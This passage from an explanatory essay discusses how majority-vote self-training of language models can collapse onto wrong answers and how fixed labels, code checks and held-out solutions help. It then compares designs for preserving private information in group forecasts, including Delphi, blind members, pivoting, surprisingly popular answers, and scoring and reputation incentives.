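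Small datasets seem to avoid this. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer to a problem nearly every time, but its answers still differed between problems and its accuracy didn't collapse. They suggest that training stopped having much effect at that point. The method compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem, so when all the answers agree, every reward equals the average and nothing is reinforced. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary, and the model can make them all agree by giving the same answer to every problem.

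*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes this as a race between two processes. With N training problems, the model settles on an answer to each one at a speed proportional to 1/N, while a tendency shared by all the problems grows at a speed independent of N. Going from 100 problems to 10,000 slows the first process a hundredfold and leaves the second unchanged. The outcome also depends on how well learning carries over between problems, and this carryover can protect against collapse. The same links between problems that let a model surpass its first vote can also destroy its accuracy.

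In the paper, directly removing the shared tendency prevented the collapse toward one answer, but in the full network another shared tendency took its place, and accuracy still suffered.

### Remedies inside the loop

One remedy is to keep the labels fixed while the model trains. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the original model once and trained on those stored votes. Accuracy rose about as much as before and remained stable. The stored votes are like blind forecasts, since training can't influence them, but any mistakes in them are permanent.

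Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, which prevented collapse through three passes over the data. This worked even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself, a method that requires no solutions. They warn that longer training could still cause collapse.

Other methods use how the votes change or how they are spread across answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often the winning answer to each problem changes and intervenes when it stops changing, because a wrong majority may be about to become permanent. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise concentrates on ruling answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the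 reward on all the answers instead of only the most common one, so a correct minority answer can still earn some reward.

These methods can slow the loss of a right answer that the model still sometimes gives. But as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward still depends on the model's own answers, and agreement among them does not independently guarantee that they are right.

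### What enters from outside

Running computer code can supply evidence that the vote lacks. In Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. Suppose six samples give the answer 15 and fail the check, while four give 12 and two of those pass. If each verified sample counts as five votes and each of the others as one, the answer 12 wins by 12 votes to 6.

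Across five small models, this raised average accuracy on the three mathematics tests by between 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points compared with ordinary majority-vote training. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 20.8%, a difference of one or two problems. Running the code catches calculation errors, but if the solution is based on a misreading of the problem and the program repeats it, the wrong answer passes and gains votes.

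The true solutions to a few problems can also help show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that setting aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough. The model's accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same step that these problems indicated for stopping.

| System | Outside information about the answer | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's question about its own price | None | Never |
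| Self-resolving market | Each forecaster's private signal | Once per forecast |
| Training on the current majority vote | What the model learned beforehand | Before the first vote |
| The same, with early stopping | True solutions to about 1% of the problems | At each accuracy check |
| The same, with code checks | The results of running programs | At every vote |

The self-resolving market and majority-vote training both reward agreement, but the market compares each forecast with a later one that should rest on more evidence. A model's 64 samples have no private evidence to add. If copies of one model joined a self-resolving market without private evidence, the final forecast would be no better a proxy for the truth than the first.

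Outside information can also correct less when it enters less often. The solutions to 174 problems can show that accuracy has begun to fall, but not which of the other 17,000 labels are wrong. A code check can change the label on a particular problem, but only if at least one sample contains the right answer, and training can eliminate that answer from the samples.

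## Designs that keep private information in the aggregate

Code checks and known solutions bring outside evidence into an ensemble. Often the members already have enough evidence between them, but some of it doesn't reach the aggregate when they consult one another. An organizer can limit this loss by changing when members see the aggregate, what they report, how the reports are combined, or what they are rewarded for.

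| Design | What it preserves | Main cost | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a blind answer, then reveal the others | Every member's first answer | An extra round | Randomized experiments |
| Keep some members blind | The blind members' signals | Those members' extra mistakes | Mathematical models |
| Ask what members think apart from other people's views | Conclusions that don't rest on deference | Members must separate the two themselves | Mostly argument |
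| Ask members to predict the average answer too | Evidence that only some members have | An extra question for everyone | Twelve datasets of human judgments |
| Pay for improving on the consensus | Evidence that members might not otherwise report | It can encourage exaggeration | Models and forecasters' records |

### Answering before looking

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert judgments without a meeting. A coordinator asks each expert for an estimate and the reasons for it, circulates an anonymous summary and invites everyone to revise, usually over two or three rounds. Experts give their first estimates before seeing anyone else's, and anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative expert to dominate.

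Becker's evenly connected networks worked in much the same way, except that people exchanged no reasons. The error of their mean estimate fell by 10%. But Delphi coordinators often stop when the estimates converge, and the Zurich experiment showed that convergence is a poor guide to accuracy. If they keep only the final round, they also lose the record of what people thought before reading the summary.

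Storing each blind answer beside the revised one preserves private information that would be lost if only the revision were kept, and it takes almost no extra effort. After enough questions with known answers, the organizer can check whether the average of the blind answers or the average of the revised ones is more accurate. The pairs also help to distinguish imitation from a response to new evidence. If three people answer 40, 50 and 60 and then revise to 45, 50 and 55, they may just have moved toward the mean. If the person who answered 60 instead moves to 75 after reading the others' reasons, averaging can't explain the change, because nobody had answered above 60.

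A system can collect blind answers but leave them out of the aggregate. After Estimize switched to blind forecasting, a user's revision still replaced their blind forecast in the consensus that Da and Huang studied. Metaculus has considered a leaderboard that would score only the last prediction each person made before the community prediction appeared.

### Keeping some members blind

A blind first answer is less useful when people can act only once, as when customers choose between two new products. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2000) examines making some people decide early. Later writers call them guinea pigs and assume they can't see one another's choices. Sgroi suggests that firms' promotions may serve this purpose, since later customers can learn from early ones.

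Guinea pigs make more mistakes than they would if they could watch others, but everyone after them makes fewer. The urn game shows how these effects balance. Suppose that each ball indicates the correct urn 2/3 of the time, that the first few people guess blind, and that everyone else sees all the earlier guesses. These numbers of blind members produce the most correct guesses:

| Group size | Average accuracy with no reserved members | Best number of blind members | Average accuracy with that number |
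|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 3 | 76% |
| 100 | 80% | 19 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 51 | 98% |

In the group of 100, the blind members are right 67% of the time and the later ones about 95%. If two more people were blinded, they would make about 0.57 fewer correct guesses between them, and the remaining 79 later members would together make only about 0.52 more. A group of ten has too few later members for blinding to help much.

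The best number of guinea pigs rises with the size of the group, but their share of the group falls. *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network* (Lu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) explains why both must happen for nearly everyone in a very large group to be right. The number has to rise because a fixed number leaves a constant risk that the guinea pigs mislead everyone else, and the share has to fall because a fixed share keeps the average accuracy down.

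Lu and colleagues also study networks in which people see only their neighbors' choices. An organizer who can't change the connections may still be able to set the order in which people choose. People who aren't connected to one another go first, followed by someone who is connected to all of them. That person's well-informed choice then spreads to the rest of the network.

Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, choose the blind members at random and prove that the probability of a correct choice approaches 1 if blind members become ever rarer but never run out. In an example from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, the nth member is blind with probability 1/n. Learning would be slow in practice, because the first thousand members would include about 7.5 blind ones on average, compared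 with 51 in the table.

Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this result with planned guinea pigs. If everyone whose place in line is a prime number can't see earlier choices, each of them is only as accurate as a single ball allows, however long the line becomes, so the probability of a correct choice doesn't approach 1 at every place. The average accuracy of the whole line still approaches 1, because prime numbers become rare and the people in between can learn from an endless supply of independent guesses.

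An organizer who wants only the group's answer doesn't face this trade-off, because the majority of 100 blind members is right more than 99.9% of the time. Guinea pigs are most useful when each person's own choice matters and can't be changed later.

### Reporting one's own impression

People who have seen the aggregate can still try to report what they would think without it. *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an independent impression as a belief someone forms without deferring to other people's beliefs, whereas an all-things-considered belief allows for such deference. The entry traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who complained in a blog comment that there was no accepted term for people's opinions before they "factored in the opinions of the others."

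An all-things-considered belief is usually the better guide to one's own decisions, but *Share Impressions Before Credences* points out that people who exchange such beliefs partly hear their own views reflected back. Suppose that Ana's impression is 80%, Ben's is 40%, and they consider each other equally reliable. Ben hears Ana's view, moves to 60% and reports that number. If Ana mistakes it for Ben's impression, she settles on 70%, which gives her own impression three times as much weight as Ben's. Averaging their impressions would have given 60%.

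Shared evidence causes the same problem in a larger group. Suppose five people have read the same report and each also has one private signal. All six sources have independent errors with a variance of 1, so each person sensibly weights the report and their own signal equally. In the average of their answers, the report gets 50% of the weight and each private signal gets 10%, although each of the six sources should get about 17%.

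The variance of that average is 0.30. Pooling the evidence would reduce it to 0.17, and averaging the five private signals without the report would give 0.20. The group therefore does worse by counting the report five times than by ignoring it.

None of these five people deferred to anyone, so all their answers were independent impressions. Asking members for their impressions can therefore remove the influence of other members' conclusions, but not the errors in a document they all read.

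People may also struggle to say what they would have thought without seeing the consensus, so an impression recorded beforehand is more trustworthy than one reconstructed afterward. If rewards depend only on accuracy, members have a reason to report their all-things-considered belief as their impression too. *Impression track records* discusses keeping separate records for impressions, which could show whose impressions deserve weight.

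The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* gives another reason to keep the two apart. Someone may accept that most experts are probably right and still find a contrary argument persuasive. According to the paper, such inclinations can make inquiring groups more accurate. A person who reports only the experts' view gives the group no chance to examine the argument against it.

### Pivoting away from shared evidence

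An aggregator can also correct for shared evidence after members have answered. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each member for an estimate and for a prediction of the others' average estimate. Their method, pivoting, uses the gap between the two to separate shared from private evidence.

Suppose shared evidence points to 100 and the members' private evidence averages 140, though nobody knows that average. Each member gives the two kinds of evidence equal weight, so the answers average 120. A member whose private evidence points to 140 answers 120. Since that is their best estimate of the truth, they expect the others' private evidence to average 120 as well. They therefore predict that the others' answers will average 110, halfway between 100 and 120. Across the group, the predictions also average 110.

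Let f̄ be the average answer, ḡ the average prediction, p the share of members who have private evidence, and w the weight they give it. For a large crowd, the corrected estimate is

$$\bar f+\frac{\bar f-\bar g}{p\,w}$$

Here p is 1 and w is ½, so the gap of 10 becomes 20, and adding 20 to 120 recovers the private average of 140. This is the right answer for a large crowd because the errors in the private signals cancel out, while the shared evidence is still one piece of evidence however many people have seen it. With only ten members, and private signals each as precise as the shared evidence, the best estimate would be about 136.

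The aggregator seldom knows p and w, and guessing too low can make the estimate far too high. If the aggregator guessed that their product was 0.1 in this example, the estimate would be 220. A safer version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap only once, which gives 130. The neutral pivot, from Rilling's *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), adds it twice, which happens to give exactly 140 here. If only half the members had private evidence, the answers would average 110 and the predictions 102.5. The minimal pivot would then give 117.5 and the neutral pivot 125, both well below 140.

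Rilling proves that, for large crowds in this model, adding the gap twice is the largest fixed correction that never has a higher expected squared error than the simple average. He then compared the methods on 12 datasets, including these:

| Task | Error of the simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Prices of pictured groceries | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
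| A biased coin, where some members saw their own extra flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| A biased coin, where some members all saw the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Winners of college basketball games (first round) | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The neutral pivot had a lower root mean squared error than the simple average on all 12 datasets, and the lowest of seven methods on eight of them. The reductions in error ranged from less than 1% to about 30%.

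Pivoting is less reliable when the better-informed members all have the same extra evidence, as in the second coin task. The correction then moves the estimate toward a single sample, whose errors don't cancel. Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped less when a coin's true chance of heads was close to 0 or 1.

The method depends on people predicting one another reasonably well. Those who assume that everyone thinks as they do will predict an average close to their own answer, which makes the gap, and therefore the correction, smaller. This may help explain why the best correction was more than five times the gap in half of Rilling's datasets. Members must also answer both questions without seeing the others' answers. If they all saw the average of 120 first, they would predict 120, and the gap would disappear.

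### Surprisingly popular answers

In *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem*, Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed a related method for questions with a few possible answers. They argue that a vote favors widely shared knowledge over specialized knowledge, and that weighting votes by confidence doesn't reliably fix this. In their method, people answer the question and predict how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted.

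A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes, but 95% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. Someone who knows both figures but isn't sure which city is the capital will predict a share between 60% and 95%. If people start with even odds and update on their own answer, their predictions average 74%. "No" gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 26%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

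The share of "no" votes depends on which answer is true, while people's predictions of that share average over both possible answers. A larger share of "no" votes than predicted is therefore evidence for "no", even though most people voted "yes".

A minority with a false belief can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and correctly predict that 10% will endorse it, while everyone else predicts 3%. The average prediction is 3.7%, so the theory is surprisingly popular. The method works if the minority holds its view because of evidence that others lack, but fails if the minority knows only that its view is unusual, or if nobody has the relevant knowledge.

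Pivoting requires members to combine evidence in roughly the way the model describes, and it produces a number. The surprisingly popular method only compares two percentages, but it can select the wrong answer outright. For numerical estimates, Peker's surprising overshoot procedure adapts the idea of comparing predictions with actual answers. The neutral pivot had the lowest error in all but four of Rilling's datasets, and the surprising overshoot had the lowest error in those four.

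### Paying for what a member adds

Members may not look for or report private evidence if copying scores just as well. Metaculus's peer score compares the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave the actual outcome with the average of the other forecasters' logarithms. This rewards forecasters for beating the others, but not necessarily for adding anything to the aggregate.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and three forecasters say 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who copies the median of 70% can expect a peer score of about 8 points, because the median is more accurate than the typical forecaster. For the same reason, an entry that only copies the market price can outrank most others on ForecastBench. Hiding the community prediction at first limits copying, but forecasters can still copy it once it is revealed.

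The market scoring rule in Galanis's experiment pays nothing for repeating the current forecast. If two traders have the same document, only the one who trades first earns anything from it. Each trader's reward therefore matches what they add to the forecast, but it depends on speed as well as knowledge.

An organizer who averages forecasts could instead pay each member the difference between the aggregate's score with and without their forecast. A member who reports the average of the others' forecasts then earns zero. But this rule encourages exaggeration. If two others say 60% and a third member believes the chance is 70%, the third member maximizes their expected payment by reporting 90%, which moves the group's average to 70%.

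### Reputation and contests

Many forecasters care less about a formal score than about what clients and employers think of them. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes how this changes the forecasts they report. Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, while a forecaster's private evidence alone points to 4%. If the two are equally precise, the honest forecast is 3%.

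Readers who trust that forecast can work out that the private evidence pointed to 4%. After the growth figure comes out, they will judge the forecaster's skill by how close that evidence was to it. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so wants readers to think the private evidence pointed to 3%. Reporting 2.5% creates that impression. Concern for reputation therefore pulls forecasts toward what everyone already believed, even if no forecaster has seen another's work.

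Readers who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become vaguer, not biased. In one equilibrium, forecasters reveal only whether their evidence was above or below the common expectation, so readers can't distinguish evidence for 2.1% growth from evidence for 6%. As in a cascade, nobody can recover the missing detail from the published forecasts.

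A contest with one prize has the opposite effect. A forecast close to the common expectation is likely to be roughly right, but if it wins, many others will have made the same forecast and will share the prize. Forecasters gain by moving away from the crowd, so they give their private evidence too much weight. If the common expectation has precision ν and the private evidence has precision τ, that weight in a very large contest is

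$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+4\nu\tau}-\tau}{2\nu}$$

compared with τ/(τ + ν) for an honest forecast. If both precisions are 1, the three motives lead to these forecasts:

| Aim | Weight on private evidence | Forecast | Error variance of one forecast | Error variance of the mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, with trusting readers | 25% | 2.5% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 3.0% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
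| Winning a large contest | 62% | 3.2% | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The contest makes each forecaster slightly less accurate but the average considerably more accurate, because averaging honest forecasts overweights the common expectation by counting it once per person. Mild overconfidence helped the Estimize consensus for the same reason. Readers who know the contestants' weights can also infer their private evidence from their forecasts.

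Real forecasters face both pressures. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) notes that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, so the market for forecasts resembles a contest. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as the contest model predicts. According to Newswise, an experiment on reputation found that forecasters misreported their information 51% of the time when the outcome was more uncertain and 63% of the time when it was less uncertain. This fits the reputation model, in which forecasters have no reason to misreport unless people already have some expectation.

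Evaluators can remedy the reputation problem by committing in advance to judge forecasts only by the size of their errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honest reporting is then the best strategy. The Brier score has this effect for probability forecasts, provided that clients and employers use it instead of judging for themselves who seems well informed.

### Members who know different things

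All these designs work better when members have different evidence. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll, who helped invent pivoting, advises looking for people whose estimates fall on both sides of the truth, so that their errors offset each other.

According to Soll, such differences arise when people have different information or training, or approach the task differently. An organizer can recruit people from different fields, mix models from different developers, or give members different documents to read. In Begin and colleagues' tests, mixing models lowered the error correlation but left much of it in place. Different documents can supply facts that members couldn't work out by reasoning, though members may then miss points that are clear only when the documents are read together.

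### When blinding isn't worth it

If ten analysts study the same public filings before they can see one another's work, the organizer pays for the same research ten times, and averaging their estimates won't remove errors in the filings. Letting one analyst summarize the filings would free the others to look for new information.

Blind estimates also add little when the aggregate is already much better than any member. Suppose a market price is ten times as precise as one person's blind estimate and their errors are independent. The best combination gives the person's estimate one-eleventh of the weight and has only 9% less error variance than the price alone, which might justify a quick guess but not a week of research.

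Blind answers also go out of date. In the earlier model of ten forecasters, the mean had an error variance of 0.10 if everyone was blind, and 0.28 if each followed the running average as closely as suited them. Suppose that news shifts the true answer with a variance of 0.02 a day, and that only the forecasters who can see the average update their forecasts. The blind mean is then more accurate for eight days and less accurate from the ninth. The organizer can avoid this by asking for new blind answers at regular intervals, or by showing members the news while hiding the aggregate.
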